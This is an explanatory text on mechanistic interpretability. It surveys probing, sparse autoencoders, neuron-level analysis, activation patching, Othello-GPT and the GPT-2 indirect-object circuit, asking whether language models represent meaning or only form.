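Replacing the invariant part with one from a sentence with a different meaning had roughly eight to ten times as much effect as replacing it with one from a paraphrase. Replacing the rest had about the same effect in both cases. That effect was not negligible, and Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the rest still contains some meaning along with the phrasing.

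The contrast in the first column is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose directions along which paraphrases barely differ, so swapping in a paraphrase's invariant part hardly changes the activation, and we would expect the output to stay much the same. Testing on new paraphrases shows that the directions weren't tailored to particular sentences, but it doesn't remove this problem. The divergence also measures only how much the output changed. If the invariant part came from the question about France's currency, the divergence could be equally large whether the model switched from "French" to "the euro" or to nonsense.

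A further test used 200 reasoning problems, each altered only slightly. In one problem, Aisha finished before Ben and Ben before Carlos, and the question was whether Aisha finished before Carlos. The altered version reversed the finishing order, which changed the answer from yes to no but kept the same names and topic. At layer 3, replacing the invariant part gave an average divergence of 0.353, compared with 0.064 for the rest. This makes it less likely that the invariant part reflects only the topic, though again we don't know whether the answers changed in the right direction.

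All of these experiments depend on someone's judgement about which sentences mean the same. One request in the dataset is to describe the cognitive benefits of regular meditation, and a supposed paraphrase is "Explain the mental effects of consistent meditation practice." But effects can include drawbacks, which a good answer to the second request might mention. Even "The dog bit the man" and its passive version differ in emphasis, since the first naturally answers a question about the dog and the second a question about the man. Dasgupta and colleagues also tested some deliberately doubtful pairs, such as "I saw the man who was holding a telescope" and "I saw the man with a telescope", where the second could mean that the speaker used the telescope.

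Probably no two sentences mean exactly the same thing in every context, so we shouldn't expect a semantically sensitive model to produce identical activations for paraphrases. Small differences in activations might reflect real differences in meaning. A more reasonable test is whether a sentence's activations are closer to those of its paraphrase than to those of a sentence with equally similar wording but a more different meaning.

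### Features that a second network finds

So far, a researcher has had to choose the pairs. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for recurring features in a very large number of a model's activations without being given pairs or labels. It learns to rebuild each activation a as a sum

a ≈ b + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>

where b and the directions d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>n</sub> are the same for every input, and f<sub>i</sub> is zero or positive and gives the strength of feature i on this input. The autoencoder usually has many more features than the activation has numbers, but its training penalises it for using many at once, so only a few have a strength above zero. The researcher then looks at the inputs on which a feature is strongest and tries to work out what they have in common.

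The best-known example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic identified millions of features in 2024. Beckmann and Queloz describe tests of one feature that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. It was sensitive to the bridge, responding to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in different languages and to pictures. These tests also use paired inputs, but the pairs have very little surface form in common.

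A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues checked whether their feature was specific to it. Other bridges and San Francisco landmarks sometimes activated the feature weakly, but its strongest activations occurred only when the input involved the Golden Gate Bridge.

Finally, they steered the model by holding the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Without steering, Claude usually answered questions about its physical form by saying that it was an AI and had none. With the feature held high, it said "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its beautiful orange colour. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the feature. The test shows that the feature can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use, where it never reaches that strength.

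Other features are more abstract. One in the same model responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, apparently as ways of getting from one place to another. In 2025, Tarng and colleagues found an eye feature that responded to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw an eye. These inputs have no obvious similarity in form.

### Do we need the second network?

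Researchers now treat these features with more caution. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several known problems. Some features never become active, and some are near-duplicates. One feature may split into several narrower ones, or a narrow feature may take over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point can also produce different features. This last problem especially complicates tests for semantic sensitivity, because a feature that appears in one training run but not another may reflect the autoencoder as well as the model.

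Sparse autoencoders are still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool in June. But in December, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) said that the company's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year. The team had been trying to understand models fully by breaking them into components, and now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

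Some researchers have returned to studying the model's own neurons. Each layer has thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes one number from the activation at a position, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the activation. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate those features.

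In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features do. In October, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in an old image-recognition model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

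Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative values separately. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a model needs for each token. They kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of one model that were in use, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9% (explained in inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*).

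Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *LLMs are not already clean* compares 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Even if each neuron were easy to describe, larger models would have far more of them to keep track of.

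In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found further support for reading neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

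However, a neuron can be easy to interpret without tracking meaning. One neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe adds the name "John" both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. Its function is clear, but the apostle and the program have only the name in common. A candidate representation of either one would have to be a state that responds to other descriptions of the same thing and not to the other John.

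## Testing whether the model uses the state

A probe can read a property from a model's activations even if nothing later in the model responds to it. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the 3,072 neurons in each layer add to an activation of only 768 numbers, so their values can change in many ways without changing the total. Suppose one neuron adds multiples of a vector v and another adds multiples of −v. Raising both by the same amount has no effect because the additions cancel out. If both were higher by the same amount when the victim was a man than when it was a dog, a probe could identify the victim from their values, even though the total passed to later layers would be the same in both cases.

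In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a pattern across one layer's neurons in GPT-2 Small that differed according to which of two names came first in a sentence. The effects of the neurons in this pattern cancelled each other out, so the pattern could not affect what the model wrote.

Researchers therefore test for use by changing the state, and they have three main ways of doing so.

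### Ablation, steering and patching

In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution, for instance by replacing it with its average over many inputs. If the model can no longer identify who needs a bandage, its answer depended on something in that component, though not necessarily information about the victim. An ablation with no effect doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the component. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier work in which normally inactive parts of a model compensated for a part that researchers had removed.

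Steering adds a vector to the activation. To get a vector for the victim, a researcher could average the activations for sentences in which a man was bitten and subtract the average for sentences in which a dog was bitten. If adding this vector changes the answer from "dog" to "man", its direction can affect the answer. The researcher also chooses how much of the vector to add, and this choice can cause problems.

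Patching copies an activation from one run into another. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and records one component's activation. She then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces that component's activation with the recorded one, and lets the remaining layers run. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps recall where landmarks are.

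Patching is well suited to testing for meaning because the researcher can choose how the two sentences differ. Suppose she patches from "The man was bitten by the dog" into "The man bit the dog", with each followed by "The one who needs a bandage is the". The answer should change from "dog" to "man". As a control, she can patch from "The dog was bitten by the man", which has the same change of construction but leaves the dog as the victim, so the answer should stay the same. She should also try the ending "The one who did the biting was the". This answer should change from "man" to "dog" if the patch swaps the roles, but it will stay "man" if the patch only makes that word more likely.

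Researchers often measure the effect with a recovery score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The clean run supplies the activation, the corrupted run is the one the researcher would like to change, and the patched run is the corrupted run with the activation copied in. For each run we could use the logit for "man" minus the logit for "dog". A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and a difference of 3 makes one token e³, or about 20, times as likely as the other. Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Then

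recovery = (2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 4/5 = 0.8

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean run's preference. The score can fall below 0 if the patch moves the preference further from the clean run's, or exceed 1 if it overshoots. A high score isn't always informative. For example, copying the whole activation at the last position after the last layer always gives a score of 1, because the model computes its answer from that activation alone. The score is more informative when the patch is small and much of the model's computation comes after it.

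### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of whether a model uses an internal state involves the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are full, but one has to replay the game to know the discs' current colours.

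In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier moves. Each move, such as "E3", was one of 60 tokens. The model received no rules and no information about the board, such as C4 being next to B4. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

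Li and colleagues tested whether the model had memorised lists of moves. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, so they trained another model on 20 million games that never started with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On move lists it had never seen, this model's top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time. Memorised lists can't explain this result, though some of the positions may have been familiar, since different orders of play can lead to the same board.

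The researchers next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer, compared with about 27% to 29% for an untrained network. Neural network probes with one intermediate layer had an error rate of only 1.7% in the seventh of the model's eight layers, but about 26% on the untrained network. If these probes had worked out the board from a record of the moves, they might have done well on the untrained network too, so the trained model had probably computed much of the board state itself.

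To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited it. To turn a white disc on E6 black, for example, they would adjust the numbers in the activation at the latest move, a little at a time, until the probe's output showed a black disc there and no change elsewhere on the board. The next layer also used unedited activations, which partly restored the white disc, so they repeated the edit in every later layer.

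If the model used the board to choose its moves, it should now choose moves that were legal on the edited board, even if they were illegal in the actual game. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the model's eight most likely moves and counted the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 test cases, the model averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 for its predictions before the edit. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and the model got at most 60 of the 1,000 cases wrong.

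Another 1,000 edits produced boards that can't occur in a legal game. The model averaged 0.06 errors with these edits, compared with 2.59 without them. This result is more impressive because the model can't have learned which moves usually follow a position that never occurs.

Li and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time to see which ones affected a given move. In the model trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. A model trained on about 140,000 championship games also used many other squares, which makes sense if it was predicting good moves and not just legal ones.

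### Mine or yours

In Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, we find out why the linear probes failed. The model doesn't record whether a disc is black or white, but whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The model records

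m = c × t

A linear probe can read m directly. To find the colour, it would have to multiply m by t, but it can only multiply by fixed weights. If a high m means "black" on half of the turns and "white" on the other half, no fixed weight on m will work for both. A probe with an intermediate layer can compute the colour from m and t. When Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75.0% at best for "black", "white" or "empty".

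The model's way of recording the board makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. Researchers can easily miss a representation like this one if they look for the categories that seem natural to people.

The discovery made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues could turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the current player's by adding a "mine" vector for that square at every layer. They could also erase a disc by adding an "empty" vector.

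| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a square, possible board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a square, impossible board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

They still had to edit several layers. This may be because later layers also use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit, or because the model undoes part of the change.

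Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven other models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. They then looked for linear maps that align one model's activations with another's. After mapping, the cosine similarity between the activations ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the models and the games. They regard this as stronger evidence that language models learn the board than earlier studies provided.

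This similarity is weaker evidence that the models use the board, because Yuan and Søgaard compared activations without changing them. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and their top predicted moves in random games were illegal 27% to 38% of the time. The similarity may therefore reflect something cruder than an accurate board, such as which squares are occupied.

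### Why this might be a spark of intelligence

Grzankowski describes Othello-GPT's board as a real spark of intelligence, if Li and colleagues have interpreted it correctly. A probe alone would leave open whether the board was only the researchers' interpretation, like the meaning an engineer gives to the bits in an ordinary computer. The edits suggest that the board also helps to explain the model's moves. Nobody designed the board into the model, so if training recruited it because of what it indicates, it meets Dretske's standard for representation. Grzankowski concludes only that Othello-GPT is doing something much more exciting than looking up answers, not that it is an intelligent player.

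The Othello case does well on the five questions from earlier. The state tracks the board accurately, and the edits show that the model uses it. In Othello, the closest equivalent to a paraphrase is a different order of moves that leads to the same position. A probe that classifies 99.6% of squares correctly must usually read nearly the same board from both orders, though comparing such pairs directly would be a stricter test.

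There is also a good argument that training selected the state for this use. Every legal move in the random games was equally likely, so the best the model could do was identify the legal moves, which depend on the board. This evidence is indirect because it comes from what training rewarded, without a comparison to a second model trained on altered games.

The state can also be wrong. After researchers edit it, the model makes moves that are illegal in the actual game but legal on the board the state now represents, so we can explain the mistake by what the state represents. A stronger test would be to find games in which the model gets a square wrong without an edit, and check whether its illegal moves fit that error.

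Like Bender and Koller's octopus, Othello-GPT received only sequences of symbols, but it seems to have learned to use a state that tracks more than the sequence. This doesn't settle what the state refers to, and Othello models also rely on some shortcuts, which limits how far the finding extends.

### Sentence structure in GPT-OSS

Othello-GPT is a small model trained on one game. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, August 2026) reports interventions on a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters. It examines how a vector can record the structure of a sentence as well as its words.

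Simply adding up the vectors for the words would lose the structure. Suppose "dog" is (1, 2) and "man" is (3, 1). If we leave out the verb, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" both add up to (4, 3). McCoy and colleagues therefore tested whether the model combines each word, which they call a filler, with a role such as subject or object. Their formula for the whole representation is

E = W(f<sub>1</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> ⊗ r<sub>2</sub> + …) + b

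where each f is the vector for a filler, each r is the vector for its role, and W and b are the same for every sentence. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid. If the biter's role is (1, 0) and the victim's is (0, 1), the biter's vector goes in the first column of the grid and the victim's in the second:

| | Biter column | Victim column |
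|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man. | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| The man bit the dog. | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

The two sentences now have different representations, although they still share the vectors for "dog" and "man".

McCoy and colleagues trained a second model, built around this formula, to imitate the vectors inside GPT-OSS. They then replaced the original vectors with the imitations and ran the rest of GPT-OSS's computation. GPT-OSS behaved largely the same on tasks involving arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The formula also worked for new combinations, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence when that word was never the subject in the training sentences.

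They also used the formula to edit sentences. For "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Since the two sentences contain the same words, the edit must have changed how the model combined the words.

This example alone doesn't separate sentence structure from word order, because "clever" also moves from second place to fifth. To separate them, we need sentences in which only one changes. Adding "yesterday" at the start moves every word along by one place but leaves "clever" as the subject's adjective. An edit based on grammar should therefore still work, while one based on the word's place would need a different role.

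Grammar and meaning can also differ. In "the lawyer was helped by the clever doctor", the subject is the lawyer, but the helper is still the clever doctor. When a sentence is changed from active to passive, a state that represents the helper should stay much the same, while one that represents the grammatical subject should change.

### When the edit creates a state the model never enters

An edit can change a model's output by putting the model in a state that no ordinary input would produce. We may then learn little from its behaviour about how it normally works. Steering can easily do this, as when researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. Patching is less likely to do so because it copies values from a real run. But patching only part of an activation combines values from two runs, and the result may still be unlike anything the model usually computes.

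The best safeguard is to keep edits within the range that the activation covers on ordinary inputs, and to measure whether they stay there. When steering, a researcher should start with a small push and see whether the effect appears before the activation leaves that range. She should also try random edits of the same size. If these change the answer just as often, the model is probably responding to the disturbance rather than the information.

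It also helps to predict exactly how the output should change. An edit that damages the model may change its answer, but it is unlikely to produce the right answer for the edited state. This is why the impossible Othello boards are convincing even though they are far from anything in training. After the edit, the model lists nearly all the legal moves on a board that can't exist, which it would not do if the edit had only confused it.

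### When a patch wakes a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues found a less obvious problem with patching part of an activation. They illustrate it with a tiny network that takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and gives the output

y = 0 × h<sub>1</sub> + 2 × h<sub>2</sub> + 1 × h<sub>3</sub>

The output always equals x, which the network gets from h<sub>3</sub>. The number h<sub>1</sub> also contains x but is disconnected from the output. The number h<sub>2</sub> is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

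Suppose we run the network on 2 and patch in values from a run on 6. The hidden values are (2, 0, 2) in the run on 2 and (6, 0, 6) in the run on 6.

| What we patch | Hidden numbers after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h<sub>1</sub> | (6, 0, 2) | 2 |
| h<sub>2</sub> | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| h<sub>3</sub> | (2, 0, 6) | 6 |
| The direction halfway between h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> | (4, 2, 2) | 2 × 2 + 2 = 6 |

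The last patch works as well as patching h<sub>3</sub>, even though the network uses neither h<sub>1</sub> nor h<sub>2</sub> to pass on x. To patch along a direction, we replace the activation's component in that direction with the component from the other run. Here the two components differ only because of h<sub>1</sub>, but the patch spreads the difference over both h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>, which makes h<sub>2</sub> active. A researcher who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that she had found where the network stores x.

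The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues gave it unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives some milk to someone. The model usually fills in "Mary". It does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second at the start. The researchers used an automatic search to find directions that carried this information, then patched them from a version that starts with "John and Mary". This should make the model take the name from the wrong position and favour "John". In the results below, 0% means the patch had no effect on the model's preference for the right name, 100% means it removed the preference, and higher figures mean it reversed the preference.

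| What they patched | Loss of preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| A direction among one layer's neurons | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| All of that layer's neurons | −8% |
| A direction in the main activation after that layer | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The direction among the neurons no longer looked important once the researchers removed the part of it that could not affect the output. Patching all of the neurons made the preference slightly stronger instead of reversing it. The direction in the main activation passed both tests. It kept most of its effect without the part that the relevant attention heads could not read, and patching the whole activation also reversed the preference, with a score of 123.6%.

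As safeguards, a researcher should remove the disconnected part of a direction and patch the whole component, and be suspicious of the result if the effect disappears. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching for directions in the main activation, since every layer's contribution must pass through it, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

They acknowledge that their interpretation isn't certain. The layer might contain two real signals about the names that normally cancel out, and patching one direction might separate them. They think this is less likely, partly because they found a direction that worked even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A random layer would be unlikely to contain the right signals.

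### When the interpretation can fit anything

A researcher might go further and test whether the model follows a whole algorithm. She needs a reversible map that separates an activation into parts corresponding to the algorithm's steps. She applies the map, swaps one part for the same part from another run, reverses the map and lets the model finish. If the model then gives the answers that the algorithm would give after the same swap, the algorithm seems to describe what the model is doing.

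*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test is uninformative if we allow any reversible map. Under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task will fit any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. Because each activation then identifies its input, a sufficiently flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself and select an activation that leads to the required output. The test can therefore succeed even if the model doesn't use the algorithm.

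The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that one can be found from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues trained such maps on a task like the one about Mary and John, using models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. On examples not used to train the map, the algorithm with a flexible, non-linear map predicted the results of 100% of swaps in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The algorithm could also be made to fit the smallest trained models, which could not do the task. By contrast, linear maps in the largest model came close to a perfect fit only as the model learned the task.

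We can't require the maps to be linear, because models may represent some things non-linearly and a linear map would miss them. But if we allow more complicated maps, nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated they can be. Researchers had the same problem with powerful probes and never fully solved it.

As a precaution, a researcher can choose the kind of map before looking at the results, and pick the simplest one she has reason to expect will work. She should then repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model and on a model that can't do the task. If the algorithm fits those models equally well, its fit to the original model isn't evidence that the original model uses it.

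It is also better to find the state without using the outputs on which it will later be tested. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network give the answers the algorithm predicted, so a good fit partly reflects that training. Li and colleagues trained their Othello probes only to read the board, then checked whether edits based on the probes changed the model's moves. Their probes were non-linear, which might still be a concern, but Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by adding a fixed vector for each square.

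## Tracing how the answer is computed

Suppose a researcher has found an activation that stands for the victim of a bite, and changing it from man to dog changes the model's answer about who needs a bandage. The model uses the activation, but earlier layers may have set it by a rule about wording, such as "take the last noun, or the first one if the sentence contains 'by'". The model could then be computing its answer entirely from surface form, even though the activation looks like a representation of the victim. To find out, she has to trace the circuit, which is the set of components that produce the answer and the connections between them.

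### Mary, John and the bottle of milk

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like "After John and Mary went shopping, John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small prefers "Mary" to "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and proposed that the model chooses between the names in three steps:

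1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They patched each attention head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the final scores directly but not through other heads. Only a few heads made much difference. They then looked for the heads that influenced those few, and so on back towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

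| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | second "John" | find the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous token heads | 2 | the word after the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | use that record to locate the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | "to" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
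| Name movers | 3 | "to" | copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | "to" | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | "to" | take over if the name movers are missing |

The heads that detect the repetition mainly pass on the position of the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the model's preference for the right name fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So the circuit avoids John mostly because of where his name stands in the sentence.

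### How well the circuit fits the model

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. They measured performance as the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. This difference was 3.56 for the whole model and fell by only 0.46 when they ablated every head outside the circuit. The circuit therefore achieved 87% of the model's performance, which they call its faithfulness.

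A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model does. If a model contained two copies of the same mechanism, and either was enough, one copy alone would look like a perfect explanation. A test of completeness can expose this by removing the same heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and comparing the results:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This difference should be small whichever heads the researcher removes. It was small when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or a class at a time, but in a search for the worst cases they found sets of heads for which it reached 3.09, nearly as much as the model's entire score. Removing all three name movers lowered the model's performance by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over.

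Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. A head matters if, with some set of other heads already removed, removing it too changes the score by at least 1% of the model's total. Every head in the circuit met this standard, though some only just did.

Overall, the circuit seems to be a good but incomplete account of how GPT-2 Small chooses between the two names.

### Does the model know anything about giving?

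Grzankowski concludes that the three steps don't amount to linguistic competence. A competent speaker might complete the sentence by reasoning that John and Mary are the only people mentioned, that John is doing the giving, and that people don't usually give things to themselves. Or she might work out how the verb relates to the noun phrases around it. The three steps involve neither kind of reasoning. Grzankowski allows that GPT-2 Small might have original intentionality about which words have occurred, but he thinks that counting names looks much more like mechanical pattern matching than like thinking.

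This account seems right about the three steps, but the experiment tells us less about giving than the account suggests. To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template. Those sentences also described someone giving something to someone, so the average would have kept any information about giving. The researchers also left the model's neurons intact, and the model couldn't do the task when they removed all the neurons after the first layer. The circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it expects a recipient's name.

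The task can also be solved by form alone, because the recipient in every standard test sentence is the name that occurs once. A person who had to complete thousands of these sentences would probably stop thinking about what they mean and look for the unrepeated name, but she would still know what giving is. Solving the task by form therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 Small has no semantic sensitivity, but success on the task was never good evidence that it had any.

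A more useful test would include sentences in which the repeated name is the right answer:

- Mary and John went to the shops because John was out of milk. She gave a bottle to ___
- Mary and John went to the shops because John was out of milk. He gave a bottle to ___

The three steps lead to "Mary" for both sentences, but the first should end with "John". A model that completed both correctly would have to do something else, though that might only be applying a rule about which names go with "she".

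### Changing the sentence

Wang and colleagues tried repeating both names by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk. The three steps then leave no name. The model wrongly preferred "John" in 23% of these sentences, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary ones. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added sentence wasn't confusing in itself. Mary's good day has no bearing on who receives the milk, so the higher error rate is strong evidence that the model relies on repetition. But the model still got about three quarters of the sentences with both names repeated right, which the three steps can't explain.

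Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated how. They ran the whole model and the isolated circuit on similar sentences, and got a surprising result:

| Times the right name appears | Whole model | Original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

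These are again differences in logits. When the right name was repeated, the circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which cut off everything outside the circuit, including the paths through which the duplicate token heads could register the second "Mary". The circuit could detect only John's repetition, so it always avoided John, the wrong answer.

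They then looked for the circuit that the whole model uses on these sentences. It had the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections when "Mary" appeared twice and 20 when it appeared three times. With these connections, the circuit's scores fell to 1.62 and 0.97, much closer to the model's. So the model uses the same heads on the new sentences, but the three-step description doesn't fit how it uses them. When both names repeat, the model seems to decide partly by order. One of the previous token heads attended mostly to whichever name came first, and the model did better when that name was the correct answer.

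Order matters in the standard sentences too. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that GPT-2 Small's circuits fell into two groups, depending on which name came first. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and a name mover selected the marked name. When the recipient came first, the same name mover relied on more general cues about repeated structure. Another language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. If the descriptions are roughly right, the model uses several methods based on form, rather than the single one described in earlier work.

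Wang's circuit matches GPT-2 Small's answer much less often when the model makes a mistake. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected 884 sentences that the model got wrong from a set of 100,000 standard sentences. The circuit reproduced the model's answer on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the other mistakes, the circuit gave the correct name, so it couldn't explain why the model had failed.

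Zhang and colleagues added back the outputs of omitted heads at 63 positions. On a new set of 26,000 sentences, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, and agreed with the model on almost as many of its correct answers as before. In one experiment on the 137 errors that the circuit reproduced only after the additions, they replaced what the added heads read at the position of the object, such as "bone", with what those heads would have read from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases.

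So the object John gives can affect whom the model names. That might be a sign of sensitivity to meaning, since some objects suit some recipients better than others. But the experiment doesn't identify which property of the object matters, and in these cases the object's influence led the model to name the wrong person.

### Copying the tokens or copying the word

Repeated names made form and meaning hard to separate, but Feucht and her colleagues found a case where the two separate much more cleanly. Models seem to have two ways of copying text, one by form and one by meaning. Psychologists have long proposed that people read in two similar ways, partly because a brain injury can damage one and spare the other. One patient, who could no longer read the letters but still had some access to the meaning, read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

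In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that copy a whole word at once. They gave a model a line of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The next line repeated the random tokens and the "w", so the model could continue with "ax" by copying from the first line. In a second version, they replaced the first line with other random tokens, so there was no "waxwing" to copy.

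They took one head's output at the token just before the final "w" in the first version, patched it into the second, and measured how much more probable "ax" became. A head that copies one token at a time would promote "w" at that point. If its output helps with "ax", it has probably carried more of the word. The concept copying score of a head is the average increase

P(c<sub>2</sub> with the patch) − P(c<sub>2</sub> without it)

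over 1,024 names and other phrases, where c<sub>2</sub> is the second token of the phrase. The token copying score uses strings of random tokens instead, and measures the increase in the probability of the very next one. Few heads scored highly on both. High-scoring concept heads tended to attend to the last token of a word, and high-scoring token heads to the token that came next.

A concept head might still carry only the spelling of a word. As a partial check, Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head promoted the second of several random tokens. The largest effect was at most a third of that for real phrases. Removing the heads provides better evidence.

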